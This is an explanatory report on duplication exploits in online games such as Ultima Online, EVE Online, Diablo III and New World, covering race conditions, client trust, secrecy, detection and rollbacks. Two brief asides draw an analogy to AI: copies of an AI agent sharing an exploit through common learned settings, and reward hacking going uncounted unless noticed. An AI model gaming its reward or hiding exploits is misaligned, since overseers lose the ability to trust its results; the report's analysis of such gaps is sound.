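Ultima Codex's *Tim Cotten on The Time the “Ultima Online” Team Burned Down Dupers’ Houses* quotes Cotten, a player who later joined the development team, explaining that the old server bundled all the character's information into a message and destroyed its own copy once the character had crossed. The character and its belongings therefore existed twice for a short time. Ordinarily nobody could do much in that time, but a delay between the servers could make it longer.

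In 1997 Cotten came across two players running back and forth over an oddly slow patch of ground and dropping little chests. They had worked out that if one of them dropped a chest on one side while the other tried to pick it up, and both were crossing at the time, each could end up with the same chest and everything in it. The events on the servers might have gone something like this:

1. Alice, who is carrying a chest with 500 coins in it, starts to cross from server A to server B.
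2. Server A sends server B a description of Alice that includes the chest.
3. Before server A deletes its copy of Alice, that copy drops the chest and Bob picks it up.
4. Server A deletes Alice. The chest now belongs to Bob, so it stays.
5. Server B creates Alice from the description, with her chest and its 500 coins.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault whose result depends on which of two operations finishes first. If server A had deleted Alice a moment earlier, there would have been only one chest. Koster said that most of the game's duplication bugs used race conditions at the borders. The cloned gold of the first months probably came from the borders too, but Simpson says only that an obscure server fault caused it.

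A crash can have the same effect as a delay. Suppose both servers save their data at 9:00. At 9:10 Alice carries her chest from server A to server B and leaves it in a friend's house, and at 9:15 server B saves again. At 9:20 server A crashes and restarts from its 9:00 save, which still includes the chest. The chest is now on both servers. If server B had crashed at 9:12 instead, it would have restarted without the chest. Server A had already deleted its copy, so the chest would have been permanently lost.

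Players could time their attempts to a server shutdown. The servers backed up their data and shut down every morning, and Cotten thought the border bugs were especially likely to produce copies when players manipulated their characters just beforehand. At least one player could also crash the servers deliberately. Locher (2018), in *Book Excerpt*, tells how Chris Mayer, a lead programmer on the game, tracked down a player who did this repeatedly. A member of staff posed as a new player and annoyed the suspect until he killed the character, which marked him as a murderer. Mayer and his colleague then watched invisibly as the suspect told his friends that it didn't matter and typed a string of unusual characters into the chat. The server did not check the size of the message, and it crashed. Mayer had expected him to do this because a crash returned the world to its last save, about half an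 hour earlier, which would undo the murder. A player could undo a payment in the same way.

Deleting the original before making the copy would prevent duplication, but then a badly timed failure would destroy players' property. It is better to ensure that both steps happen or neither does, as with the two changes that make up a gold payment in RuneScape. A single database can do this routinely, but it is much harder with two servers that save at different times and can crash separately.

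Games newer than Ultima Online have had the same problem. In 2021 Amazon updated its game New World to let players move their characters between servers, and players soon found a way to duplicate large amounts of gold, PC Gamer's *Amazon will ban New World players exploiting gold duplication bug* reported.

### Trusting the player's computer

An online game runs partly on the player's own machine. This part, the client, draws the world on the screen and exchanges small messages, or packets, with the server. *The Laws of Online World Design*, Koster's collection of sayings among people who build these games, includes the warning "The client is in the hands of the enemy," which he did not claim to have invented. Players can change any program on their own computers, so the server should never trust a message from the client.

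Encrypting the messages doesn't help much, as Koster explains in *How to hack an MMO*. The client has to decrypt a message before it can use it, so the operator has to send players the key too. Once the message is decrypted, a player can read it from the computer's memory. Players can also ignore messages, alter them, or send commands faster than the designers expected.

Many of these tricks give an advantage without creating any money. Ultima Online sent each client a message that made the screen dark at night and in dungeons, and some players blocked it, according to Koster's *CGDC Presentation*. Players can create money when the server accepts a figure from the client that it should calculate itself. Suppose a player sells ten potions to a shopkeeper, and the client sends a message offering them at 40 coins each. A player who changes 40 to 4,000,000 receives 40 million coins instead of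 400. A safer client would report only that the player wants to sell ten potions. The server would then check that the player has ten, look up the price and calculate the total.

Final Fantasy XIV seems to have had a fault of this kind, which its operator quietly repaired in October 2013. Siliconera's *Final Fantasy XIV Had A Major But Quiet Hiccup Some Time Ago* describes a client-side exploit that could turn a handful of ordinary potions into a fortune in gil, the game's currency. Players could give themselves more gil than everyone else on the server combined, or raise a character to the highest level instantly. Siliconera understood that exploiters sold the gil to professional traders, who resold it to other players. It did not say which messages the players altered, but such varied effects suggest that the server accepted several kinds of value from the client without checking them.

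On MUD-Dev (2004), a mailing list for developers, the designer Damion Schubert described earlier mistakes by his own team on Meridian 59, an online game from the 1990s. Players normally had to stand in front of a shopkeeper to buy anything. The client enforced this, so it had never occurred to Schubert that the server should check it too. Players wrote a program that sent purchase messages directly, which let them buy from almost any shopkeeper in the game. Schubert's team added the check, but in the same update a programmer accidentally removed the lower limits on a new character's abilities. The ordinary client still enforced those limits, but within about two hours players found that the server accepted an extremely low number from an altered message, and that the number wrapped round to an extremely high one.

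Schubert added that the company's testers could not have caught the shop fault even if they had thought of it, presumably because they used the same client as everyone else. Tests run through that client can send only the messages it allows.

Designers know the rule and still break it, mostly for speed. A server that sent everything as needed and verified every movement would need more bandwidth and computing power, and players would notice the delay. Koster concluded that designers create these weaknesses because they want to trust the client. Some operators try to police the client with a second program on the player's computer. Blizzard's Warden checks for known cheating tools while World of Warcraft is running, but because it also runs on the player's computer, a skilled player can feed it false information. RPG Site's 2021 report *New World's wealth transfer options are still disabled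 due to exploits* attributed the duplication of gold and items in that game to players who altered packets. Amazon switched off every way of transferring wealth while it worked on a repair.

Servers can also skip a check without the client causing it. In EVE Online, for example, reactors produced valuable materials without the necessary ingredients.

### What the faults have in common

In all of these faults, the game has two records of something that should have only one value, and nothing forces them to agree.

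| Fault | The two records | What the player repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Number overflow | The gold taken for an auction and the gold due back | Listing and cancelling |
| Copy then delete | The chest on the old server and on the new one | Crossing the border, or restoring an old save |
| Trust in the client | The price in the player's message and on the server | Sending the altered message |
| Skipped check | The goods produced and the ingredients used | Running the same process again |

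The Diablo III auction house would have prevented the exploit if it had put each seller's gold in a holding account and paid refunds only from there. It would have taken in 1,705,032,704 gold and then tried to pay out 6 billion, so the refund would have failed. The player would have lost gold and complained to Blizzard, but the exploit would not have added trillions of gold to the economy. Instead, the game calculated the refund separately and paid it whether or not it had collected the gold.

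A disagreement between records makes a much larger fortune if the player can repeat the process. Several of the exploits did this by reversing a transaction. The player cancelled the auction, walked back across the border, or returned the server to an old save. Reversing a transaction should leave everyone exactly where they started:

profit per cycle = amount returned − amount taken = 0

In Diablo III this came to 6,000,000,000 − 1,705,032,704 = 4,294,967,296. A player can look for such a fault without understanding the code, by doing something, undoing it and counting the coins. Operators can automate this test, but they have to include very large sums, slow connections and crashes, because the records usually agree under normal conditions. A profitable cycle does not always need a software fault. In Habitat, a graphical online world from the 1980s, players earned unlimited tokens from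 vending machines through what Koster calls an economic loophole.

Several of these faults did no harm until a change elsewhere in the game removed a limit that had been protecting the code by accident. Diablo III's auctions were safe while $250 could not buy 4.3 billion gold. Meridian 59's shops were safe while everybody used the standard client. Ultima Online had no server borders to exploit until it outgrew a single server. The people who removed these limits were trying to keep up with inflation or make room for more players, and had no reason to think about duplication. The code depended on the limits but did not enforce them. If Diablo III's auction code had rejected any amount above 4,294,967,295, the larger stack would only have produced an error message.

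## How quickly exploits were found and how long they stayed secret

A fault in a game's code does no damage until a player finds it, and players have taken anywhere from a few hours to several years to do so. The damage then depends on whether the finder keeps quiet or makes a video about it, and on how soon the operator notices and fixes the fault.

### Four intervals

An exploit's life has four intervals: from the appearance of the fault to its first use, from then until many players know about it, from then until the operator detects it, and from detection to repair. The first interval is shorter when players look for faults, and the second is longer when players who know about the exploit keep it secret. The third depends on the operator's support staff and analysts, and the fourth depends on its programmers.

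The table gives dates for eight exploits. Each interval is the time between the dates in adjacent columns. A blank cell means the date is unknown.

| Exploit | Fault appears | First known use | Widely known | Operator notices | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultima Online, cloned gold | | 1997 | Within hours of discovery | Early on | Months after launch |
| Dark Age of Camelot, double login | | About 2001 | | | About 2013 |
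| Ultima Online, gold bug in a patch | Late 2003 | Late 2003 | | | 5 December 2003 |
| EVE Online, starbase reactors | Probably 24 November 2004 | Before 2007 | December 2008 | 7 December 2008 | By 19 December 2008 |
| EverQuest II, broker bug | | Months earlier, by one reader's account | | August 2005 | |
| Final Fantasy XI, extra treasure | | Well before November 2008 | | November 2008 | 26 November 2008 |
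| Diablo III, auction overflow | 7 May 2013 | Within 18 hours | Within about a day | Within hours | Within about a day |
| The Elder Scrolls Online, guild banks | By 4 April 2014 | Reportedly 4 April | 17 or 18 April | Same day | Same evening |

The dates of first use, on the left, are the vaguest, because an operator usually knows when it repaired its own code but can date the first use only if its records go back far enough. Square Enix, which runs Final Fantasy XI, discovered in November 2008 that players were collecting extra copies of treasure, and it stopped this with emergency maintenance on the 26th. Staff then searched more than a year's worth of logs, according to the company's statement in Ten Ton Hammer's *Square Enix Smacks FFXI Offenders*. Destructoid's *Hundreds banned from Final Fantasy XI, now coping with reality again* reported that players had known about the glitch long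 before Square Enix did, but did not say how long.

An operator may also detect an exploit before most players have heard of it, as CCP did with the starbase exploit in EVE Online.

### Ultima Online's cloned gold

The players who cloned gold in Ultima Online's first months could also clone reagents, the ingredients that magic spells use up, according to Simpson.

Word spread quickly because players had already built websites about the game. A search on AltaVista, a popular search engine of the time, found almost 8,000 pages that mentioned it. Some explained the game's inner workings so thoroughly that the developers used them instead of their own documents, which were less up to date. Simpson thought every subscriber would know about an exploitable bug within hours of its discovery. Copies of an AI agent that share one set of learned settings would not need to write or read such pages to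 share an exploit.

The programmers also discovered the cloning early but took a long time to fix it. There were about 100,000 players, and often only one programmer understood the server code well enough to repair it. Simpson called it "Hacker's Law" that "exploits will always be found faster than fixes."

This seems a fair description of Ultima Online's first year, but it is too strong as a general rule. An operator can stop people using a fault without repairing it. Blizzard closed Diablo III's auction houses while its programmers worked on a fix, and the developer of The Elder Scrolls Online shut the guild banks. Ultima Online's operator may not have had this option. If the cloning did happen at the borders between servers, the operator could hardly forbid players to walk across the map.

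The existing worlds filled with gold during the delay. Estimates of the inflation ranged from a factor of hundreds of thousands to a factor of millions. Players gave up on gold and bartered or gave things away. One designer said nobody could tell how well the original economic design had worked, because counterfeiting had "destroyed the 'experiment'".

Fixing the bug did not remove the gold. The designers thought a progressive tax might work but that players would never accept it. They had shopkeepers sell expensive blue armour, which barely reduced the money supply and angered the players who made armour for a living. They also auctioned a special red hair dye. Players queued for hours, and staff had to put up partitions and post guards to stop people cutting in line and break up fights. The auction brought in a lot of gold but took too much staff time to be worth repeating.

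The inflation figures overstate the damage. Worlds that opened after the fix never had the problem, and gold could not buy much that players wanted apart from reagents, which they could duplicate anyway. Simpson noticed more castles and other expensive goods in the older worlds, although the age of those worlds could also explain this. Richer worlds did not attract more players, and many people left them for newer ones, where they still had something to work for.

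### EVE Online's free materials

EVE Online's starbase exploit probably lasted four years. The players who used it kept it secret, and support staff misunderstood the few reports they received. *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009) describes the company's investigation of the code, the markets and the handling of complaints.

A starbase is a small factory that players build in space. Silos store materials, and reactors turn them into more valuable ones. The player links these parts into a chain, for instance from silo A through a reactor to silo B, and a control tower runs the chain once an hour.

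Moving items around puts a load on the database, so the reactor never really held anything. It only kept a flag, a yes-or-no note of whether it had produced goods. Every hour the control tower went through two stages:

1. It visited each reactor, saved the flag from the previous hour, and checked whether the ingredients were available. If they were, the reactor used them up and set its flag to "yes" again.
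2. It visited each silo. If the saved flag of the reactor feeding that silo was "yes", the silo added a batch of goods.

The order of visits mattered, so the tower started with the parts that had no incoming links. A silo could start a chain because it might already be full, but a reactor always needed ingredients. The programmers assumed that a reactor without incoming links would never be running, so they made the tower skip it to save a little computing time.

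But a player could let the chain run normally for a few hours and then remove the links into the reactor. The tower then skipped the reactor, so the reactor's flag stayed at "yes" from the last real batch. Silo B checked the flag every hour and kept adding goods, although the reactor was no longer using any ingredients. CCP fixed the bug by making the tower visit every reactor, with or without links.

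The exploiters duplicated materials and sold them to other players for ISK, so counting the game's currency would have revealed nothing wrong.

### Four years of missed reports

Players could build starbases from 24 November 2004. Svarthol (2008) explained in *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* that the code had changed very little between then and February 2007, when CCP knew the bug was exploitable, so the company assumed the bug had been there from the start.

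CCP eventually found three old petitions, or requests for help, about the reactors, two from late October 2005 and one from late October 2007. Each time, staff treated the problem as a fault in one player's starbase. They usually had the structures packed up and hoped this would fix it. In one of the 2005 cases, they asked the player for a bug report, then closed the report because testers could not reproduce the fault. No procedure required anyone to ask the player for the exact steps. Staff also had poor documentation and hardly any logs, so they would have struggled to investigate even if they had tried.

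Staff's handling of the 2007 petition was the more serious failure. They correctly filed it as an exploit but treated it as one player's problem. Players were only just building the largest operations then, and CCP later concluded that the exploit had its greatest effect in the second half of 2008. An investigation in autumn 2007 might have prevented most of the damage.

Another player filed a petition in early December 2008. The petition was in the queue for five days before CCP read it on 7 December. Within another four days, the company had banned more than 70 accounts.

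CCP repeatedly moved back its estimate of when the exploit began. Egan's *CCP Games on the extent and impact of EVE's starbase exploit* reports that on 14 December CCP's economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, could confirm use only since March 2008. By 19 December staff had restored older databases that showed the same players using the exploit in January. According to the final report, it had existed on a small scale until 2007. A banned player had claimed from the beginning that it had been running for four years. CCP's early dates reflected how much old data it had restored, and operators who don't keep old data will tend to underestimate how long an exploit has lasted.

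### Why the market did not reveal it

When CCP found the exploit, 232 reactors were running without ingredients at 178 starbases. Seven corporations (organised groups of players) owned them. The largest operation had 81 reactors and the smallest had three. CCP valued the output of the reactors it found at 6.7 trillion ISK after running costs, and three corporations accounted for 88 percent of that. Allowing for older reactors and higher past prices, it estimated the total profit at six to twelve trillion ISK. CCP banned 134 accounts.

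The 6.7 trillion ISK was a great deal of money for seven corporations, but it was only about 0.7 percent of the more than 964 trillion ISK that players traded on EVE's market in 2008. The exploit had a much larger share of particular markets. CCP roughly estimated early on that it accounted for 35 percent of ferrogel, a material used to make advanced Tech II equipment.

CCP still missed it, partly because the fake ferrogel entered the market gradually. Trade in ferrogel and a similar material, fermionic condensates, had been growing steadily with demand since 2005, so further growth looked normal. Much of the output never reached the open market because the exploiters used it in their own factories or sold it privately. They also traded in expensive goods to hide where their money came from.

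From the middle of 2008, the quantity of both materials rose while their prices fell. Growing demand usually raises both, so this pattern suggests a new source of supply. Honest players building more starbases would have had the same effect, so the pattern could not have proved that there was an exploit. CCP had to look at individual traders to see the cause. The ten biggest exploiters' ferrogel sales had grown more slowly than the rest of the market's for years, then jumped in June 2008.

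High prices had drawn them into the business in the first place. A starbase costs money to set up and run, whether or not its reactors use ingredients:

profit = value of goods produced − cost of the starbase

Until 2007, the costs of running the exploit on a large scale probably outweighed the benefit. CCP introduced invention, a new way to make Tech II equipment, in late 2006, and demand for the materials rose. Prices climbed again with the Trinity expansion in December 2007. Honest manufacturers had to pay more for dysprosium and promethium, two scarce ingredients that alliances fought wars over, but the exploiters needed neither. The exploiters expanded their operations through the first half of 2008, until their own output pushed prices down.

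Two of the corporations, including the one with the most reactors, were selling their proceeds for real money. Two others had put nearly everything they earned into more starbases, and the remaining three had passed ISK and goods to their members' other characters. Most players learned of the exploit only after CCP had acted. Speculators then bought up the materials, and fermionic condensates eventually reached a record price.

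### A new patch and a new game

Patches can introduce new faults. In late 2003 a patch meant to improve Ultima Online's economy also let players produce far too much gold. Slashdot's *Ultima Online Patch Introduces Economy-Wrecking Bug?* (2003) quotes Play Money, a blog by the writer Julian Dibbell, who reported that some players had made a few hundred million gold pieces in a week. One player claimed to have made more than 700 million on a single server, then worth nearly $10,000. The operator fixed the bug on 5 December. Dibbell worried that the price of gold would fall from $14 to $7 per million once the new gold had circulated.

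A Slashdot reader said players bought cloth from a shopkeeper, cut it into bandages and sold the bandages back at a profit. If so, this was a badly set faucet, much like the shopkeepers who bought unwanted shirts, and not duplication.

The Elder Scrolls Online had a duplication bug when it opened on 4 April 2014, and possibly earlier. Groups of players could keep goods in a shared guild bank, and depositing a stack of materials there in a certain way duplicated it. Players could sell the copies to shopkeepers for gold. GameSpot's *The Elder Scrolls Online players discover serious item duping exploit* reported that a Reddit post brought the bug to public attention, and that the developer, ZeniMax Online Studios, switched off guild banks that morning.

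GamesRadar's *Has The Elder Scrolls Online's duping bug doomed its economy?* said the bug had existed for at least two full weeks and counted about a dozen YouTube videos explaining it. Some players said that people had reported it during beta testing before launch. The exact day ZeniMax acted is slightly unclear. UESP, a fan-run reference site, dates the patch that changed guild banks to 17 April, but a statement in Game Informer's *Bethesda Offers Statement Regarding Item Duping Bug In The Elder Scrolls Online* (2014), published on the 19th, says the company identified the bug "yesterday".

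In *State of the Game Address*, studio director Matt Firor (posting as ZOS_MattFiror) said that programmers fixed the guild-bank bug the same evening. The company banned the worst offenders, along with some innocent players whose accounts it restored within about eight hours. Firor also mentioned a second, much smaller duplication bug involving emails from computer-controlled assistants. He denied that the guild-bank bug had destabilised the economy, but GamesRadar described it as "in shambles". Neither published any figures on the money supply.

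Firor's post suggests one reason detection took two weeks. Gold sellers and automated players accounted for up to 85 percent of the messages to customer service, and staff were slow to reach the rest. A report about guild banks could easily have sat in the queue, as the last petition did in EVE.

### Manfred

A man known as Manfred made his living from exploits for about twenty years. He explained some of them at a hacking conference in Las Vegas in his talk *Twenty Years of MMORPG Hacking* (Manfred, 2017), which covered games from Ultima Online to The Elder Scrolls Online. He told Vice, in *For 20 Years, This Man Has Survived Entirely by Hacking Online Games*, that he had found more than 100 publicly unknown faults in over 20 games. Most of this comes only from Manfred, although Vice's reporter watched a recording in which his money in the game WildStar rose to more than 18 quintillion.

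Manfred's longest-running exploit, which he described on the podcast Darknet Diaries, was in Dark Age of Camelot, a fantasy game that opened in 2001. He handed his gold and equipment to a second character, then logged in again without logging out. The server loaded a fresh copy of the original character from its database, still carrying everything he had given away. Each repetition could double his money, so twenty repetitions would turn one coin into 2^20, or 1,048,576. Vice reports that the exploit made money for twelve years. Manfred told the podcast that it lasted about fourteen, until 2013, but the game was only about twelve years old by then.

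Manfred had learned to be discreet in Ultima Online. The server let players demolish anyone's house if they had the menu for a house of their own open. Manfred knocked down other players' houses, built on the land and sold the new houses for around $2,000 each. This was closer to theft than duplication, since land in the game was limited. Once, the owner of a vanished tower called a game master, an employee who helps players inside the game. Manfred stood nearby, disguised as a beginner, and watched the game master fail to work out what had happened. After twenty minutes, Manfred concluded that the game didn't record who had demolished what.

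He sold houses for three or four years. Then he reported a different bug and was banned for it. In revenge, he spent a Sunday night demolishing hundreds of houses across several servers. By Monday the operator had received so many complaints that it restored the servers to their state before the attack and disabled housing until it could fix the fault. The operator could overlook one angry player much more easily than hundreds, even though the fault had been just as easy to exploit all along.

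After that, Manfred tried to keep players and operators from noticing anything. "The best hacks are the invisible ones," he told Vice. He also found he could reuse what he knew. Almost every game had some kind of number overflow, and he said Final Fantasy XIV had the same exploits as Final Fantasy XI. An experienced exploiter can try a list of old tricks on the day a new game opens, which probably shortens the time before an exploit is first used.

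He stopped in about 2016, when many operators were already selling game currency themselves. He told Vice that he didn't think it was fair to compete with them. According to Euronews (2024), he stopped because he and others like him had lost their buyers.

### What decides the speed

The number of players strongly affects how soon someone finds a fault. Suppose an ordinary player has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in an hour of play. With 100,000 people playing at once, someone will find it after about 10 hours on average. A team of 100 testers would need about 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of continuous play. This is why a company can test a game carefully and still see players break it on the first day. But the calculation should count only people who use the relevant feature and might trigger the fault by accident. Relatively few EVE players ran reactors, and fewer would have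 cut the links to one that was working properly.

Large, sudden gains are easier for both players and operators to notice. A player whose gold doubles knows immediately that something is wrong, while one whose silo receives an extra batch may think it is a harmless glitch. Slashdot's *Crackers Slam EQ2 Economy* (2005) reports that Sony's alarms went off in August 2005 when the amount of money in EverQuest II rose by a fifth in about 24 hours. One reader there said that people had noticed the underlying problem months before, but that it took until then for enough of them to learn how to exploit it reliably.

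Publicity brings in more exploiters but also alerts the operator. In The Elder Scrolls Online, some players had known about the exploit for two weeks without triggering a shutdown, but the Reddit post led to one within hours. Square Enix learned of another duplication exploit in Final Fantasy XI from a bug report on the night of 12 November. When it announced its response a few days later, parts of the method were already on fan sites, as FFXIAH's *Regarding an Item Duplication Exploit* shows. Publicity does the most harm when the operator cannot stop the exploit promptly, as in Ultima Online, where thousands of players knew about the exploit and it went unrepaired for months.

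Resale value gives people a reason to look for faults and keep them secret. IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Dirty* describes Richard Thurman, who earned more than $25,000 a month at his peak by selling Ultima Online gold. He got the gold without duplicating it, by having 30 computers play the game automatically, cooking chickens and selling them to taverns. He spent two years perfecting the system. Someone willing to put that much work into getting gold would obviously be interested in a way to copy it.

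A seller also has to avoid flooding the market. Manfred could create as much gold as he liked in Dark Age of Camelot, but he could sell only as much as other players wanted. Every competitor who learned the trick would have lowered the price he could get, which gave him a reason to keep it secret that someone who duplicates gold to show off doesn't have.

An exploit becomes much harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. Suppose each person who knows about an exploit has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any month. The chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.99^12, or about 89 percent, if one person knows, and 0.99^600, or about 0.2 percent, if fifty people know. Seven corporations in EVE kept their exploit secret through most of 2008, which suggests that people who are making money together are unusually careful.

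### Exploits missing from the record

The table includes only exploits that someone revealed or an operator noticed, and the ones it omits are likely to be well hidden. Suppose a game has ten conspicuous exploits, each of which its operator finds within a week, and ten well-hidden ones, of which the operator finds four before the game closes. Ten of the fourteen recorded exploits, or 71 percent, will have lasted less than a week, although the true figure is 50 percent. The recorded average duration will also be too short, because it excludes the six exploits that lasted longest.

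Manfred's career suggests that the number of unreported exploits could be large. If his count is right, he alone found over 100 faults that had never become public, far more than the eight exploits in the table. Not all of them created money, and he may have exaggerated. Even so, the Dark Age of Camelot exploit is on record mainly because he decided to give a talk.

The record also leaves out many short, unremarkable cases. An operator that repairs a small bug before anyone gets rich has little reason to announce it, and one Slashdot reader was surprised that Sony had disclosed the EverQuest II exploit at all. Leaving these cases out biases the average in the opposite direction, so nobody can use the published cases to calculate how long a typical exploit lasts. The published cases do show that an exploit can last for years in a busy game whose operator is looking for cheats. AI developers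 have the same difficulty estimating how common reward hacking is, because they can count only the cases that someone has noticed.

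## How operators detected, repaired and punished duplication

An operator that discovers duplication has to stop it quickly, often before anyone understands the cause. It then has to repair the code, remove the extra money and decide which players to punish. Several operators have published what they did at each stage, though later accounts have changed some of their figures.

### Finding the extra money

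Players often know about a fault long before the operator does, so reading their messages is the easiest way to detect one. This fails when nobody acts on the messages, as with the petitions about EVE Online's reactors. It also failed in EverQuest II. In April 2005, Sony Online Entertainment thanked players for reports that had helped it ban more than 700 accounts in two weeks (*Over 700 Exploiters?*, 2005). But players' early warnings about the broker, the system through which characters sell items to each other, did not prevent the outbreak of duplication there in August. A Slashdot reader reported that the game's producer, Scott Hartsman, accepted the blame and said his team had repaired some holes but used others to improve its tracking tools. According to the reader, Hartsman said the team would not do this again, because the August outbreak had shown how much harm even a short delay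 could do.

Operators can also detect duplication by comparing how much currency a game creates with how much it destroys. *Astromech Stats* (Koster, 2004) describes how the team behind Star Wars Galaxies, another Sony game, noticed that sinks were destroying more credits than faucets were creating. Credits should have become scarce and some players should have gone bankrupt, but neither happened. The team concluded that many of the credits in circulation were counterfeit, searched for a duplication bug and found one.

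Suppose players hold 100 million credits and the game destroys 2 million more than it creates each day. Players should run out after 50 days, so if they are still spending as usual on day 60, credits must be coming from somewhere else. In a real game, operators may not know exactly how much players have saved, and the team's conclusion was only a good guess until it found the bug.

Operators can detect duplication faster with alarms on sudden changes than by noticing that an expected shortage hasn't appeared. Sony's alarms went off within about a day when EverQuest II's money supply jumped. Koster's team also watched for large changes in one player's wealth, which he called "often, but not always, a sign of cheating or duping".

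Operators can mark each rare item so that copies can be detected. Tim Cotten, who had watched two players clone chests in Ultima Online before he joined its developers, later built what he called a global hash registry for the game's rarest items. PC Gamer reports that he compared it to an invisible dye that only the developers could see. Such a registry typically stores an identifying code for each item, so if two swords have the same code, one is a copy. The team let the registry run for a few weeks before acting, and the dupers, unaware of it, kept selling.

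Marking works better for items such as swords than for currency, because a game usually stores a pile of coins as a single number. If a player combines 500 copied coins with 500 genuine ones, the database just contains the number 1,000.

### False alarms

Sudden wealth is weak evidence that a particular player duplicated currency. The player may have sold a rare sword or be holding a guild's savings. According to a Slashdot reader, Sony banned many accounts during the EverQuest II outbreak, including characters that guilds used as banks, mainly because they had "too much money for their level".

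Blizzard expected similar mistakes when it announced a "Temporary Economy Hold" in October 2026, during testing of World of Warcraft: Forever. The hold is meant to catch people who buy or sell gold for real money, whether or not anyone duplicated the gold. A suspected account has limited use of trade, mail, guild banks and the auction house while staff investigate. GamesRadar+'s *World of Warcraft* reports that Blizzard warned there "may be false positives" at first. Blizzard also said people who played normally were unlikely ever to see the restriction.

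Both statements can be true, even if most of the accounts on hold are innocent. Suppose a game has a million players, of whom 1,000 have illicit gold. An alarm catches 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags one honest player in 200:

- guilty accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- innocent accounts flagged: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

An honest player has only a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged, but about 85 percent of the flagged accounts belong to honest players. An operator that banned all the flagged accounts would do more harm than the cheats. A hold does much less damage, because staff can lift it after reviewing the account. Blizzard put similar locks on the Blackmaw Hold farmers a month later, before deciding whom to suspend.

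### Closing New World's economy

Twice in one month, Amazon stopped everyone in New World from trading. It had first switched off only character transfers between servers, which the October 2021 patch had introduced. A few transferred characters had arrived with an error. PCGamesN's *New World character transfers are on hold* explains that if one of these characters sent gold to another player and logged out, the game saved the payment only for the recipient, so the sender logged back in with all the gold. Transfers stayed off for a couple of weeks, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns wealth and character transfers back on*.

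More duplication bugs appeared, and around the start of November Amazon disabled "all forms of wealth transfer between players". Kotaku Australia printed the notice, which covered sending currency, guild treasuries, the trading post and direct trade. The site blamed code that players could type into the chat box to make the game give a quest reward repeatedly. Amazon later blamed a bug in direct trading that players exploited with altered packets. There may well have been several faults at once. Disabling every kind of transfer lets an operator act before it knows which explanation is right.

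The closure was hard on honest players. They still owed taxes on their houses, and companies (the game's guilds) still had to maintain their towns, but players could not raise the money by selling to each other. RPG Site described the players as "bleeding money". In a post reproduced in Icy Veins' *Developer Blog on Most Current New World Issues*, Amazon apologised and promised to make it up to players or companies that could not pay because of the closure.

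The closure also created a new way to duplicate coins. PC Gamer's *Players are accidentally triggering New World's latest gold duplication exploit* reports that when a company tried to pay for a town upgrade from its treasury, the game added the price to the treasury instead of subtracting it. Since the upgrade never started, the player could press the button again. One player pressed it about ten times, thinking it wasn't working. Amazon did not publish the cause, but the game would behave this way if it blocked the payment, treated the purchase as a failure and refunded money it had never taken. Diablo III's auction house had much the same bug.

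Amazon repaired the trading and upgrade bugs and reopened the economy. International Business Times also lists a fix for a duplication exploit that used storage sheds and the trading post. Players then found they could duplicate furniture, including trophies, which are valuable because they make their owners stronger. Inven Global reports that players described the exploit on the game's forums over a weekend and that one showed how easy it was to repeat. Amazon closed the economy again and, according to GameSpot's *Amazon Has Banned More Than 1,200 New World Cheaters Following Economy Shutdowns* (2021), reopened it on 16 November.

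### Why a repair may not last

Amazon had to close the economy again because its repair had protected trading but not housing. PC Gamer's *New World permabans over 1200 accounts for duping exploits* quotes the company's explanation that players had used "a similar attack against a different game system". When several features share a weakness and only one is repaired, exploiters move to another. Amazon said it would go on to correct or replace other vulnerable systems, which is slower but deals with more than one exploit at a time.

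ARC Raiders, a shooter in which players fight over equipment and try to get home with it, had a similar run of faults in 2026. In *Arc Raiders dupe glitches might finally be dead after Embark squashes them*, Bardhan (2026) welcomed a patch from its developer, Embark Studios, on 24 June. Fifteen days later Embark had to release another. By then, GamesRadar+ guessed in *I'm starting to lose track of Arc Raiders dupes at this point* that the number of duplication exploits had reached double digits. The latest involved dropping items at exactly the right moment, which sounds like the race conditions at Ultima Online's server borders.

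Operators have sometimes failed to fix even the original bug. According to a Slashdot reader, after an emergency shutdown of all EverQuest II servers on 7 August 2005, Sony either kept the broker closed or opened it briefly, closing it again when somebody noticed that the bug was still there.

An emergency measure can also break something that used to work. New World's town upgrades presumably worked while companies could spend from their treasuries. When Amazon switched off payments, it put the upgrade code in a situation its programmers had probably never tested. Amazon had to act within hours, so it had little time to test every feature that involved a payment.

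### Rollback or targeted removal

Repairing the code leaves the duplicated money in players' accounts. A full rollback to a save from before the exploit removes all of it, even coins that nobody has traced, but it also erases everything honest players have done since. The later the operator finds the exploit, the more play a rollback erases. CCP would have had to erase four years of play to undo EVE Online's reactor exploit completely. Blizzard considered a rollback for Diablo III after a much shorter exploit but decided against it.

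An operator can instead roll back only the suspected accounts, but if two accounts have traded and only one is restored to an earlier state, their records no longer match. Suppose Alice gives Bob a sword on Tuesday. If the operator restores only Bob's account to Monday, the sword disappears, because Alice has already given it away. If it restores only Alice's account, the rollback duplicates the sword, because Alice gets it back while Bob still has it.

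Targeted removal avoids this by tracing duplicated goods through the records and deleting them wherever they went. Sony did this in EverQuest II. Its alarms went off on a Saturday, and by Sunday it had removed most of the duplicated currency. One Slashdot reader admired the company for rolling back the economy without rolling back the game world. But Sony had locked every account that had received duplicated money, including those of players who had merely sold something to a duper. The same reader said most of these accounts were working again by the end of the weekend, but another said many people were still having problems more than a week later.

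Later accounts of the outbreak disagree about what rose by 20 percent. Sony's spokesman said that the amount of money in the game had increased by a fifth. KingLeonard's *Counterfeit goods rock virtual world* (2005), a blog post quoting New Scientist, reports this as 20 percent inflation, and IEEE Spectrum places the episode in the original EverQuest. The spokesman's version is more reliable because he was describing his own company's measurements. Money and prices need not rise together, and the New Scientist report says that the prices of duplicated goods fell sharply. It also says that the fault turned one item into two, so for the money supply to rise, players must also have sold copies to computer-run shopkeepers or copied the coins.

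New World's figures changed in a similar way. Amazon said its first round of bans, on 2 November, eliminated over 80 percent of the duplicated value. By 15 November it had removed 98 percent "of remaining duped items and Coin". If the second percentage applies to what was left after the first round, at most 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percent, survived. AltChar's *New World bans around 1700 players for duping* applies the 98 percent to everything, which would leave 2 percent. The article also adds Amazon's 460 "additional" bans to the 1,200 Amazon had announced and gets 1,660. But Amazon's "over 1200" covered both exploits together, so it may already include the 460.

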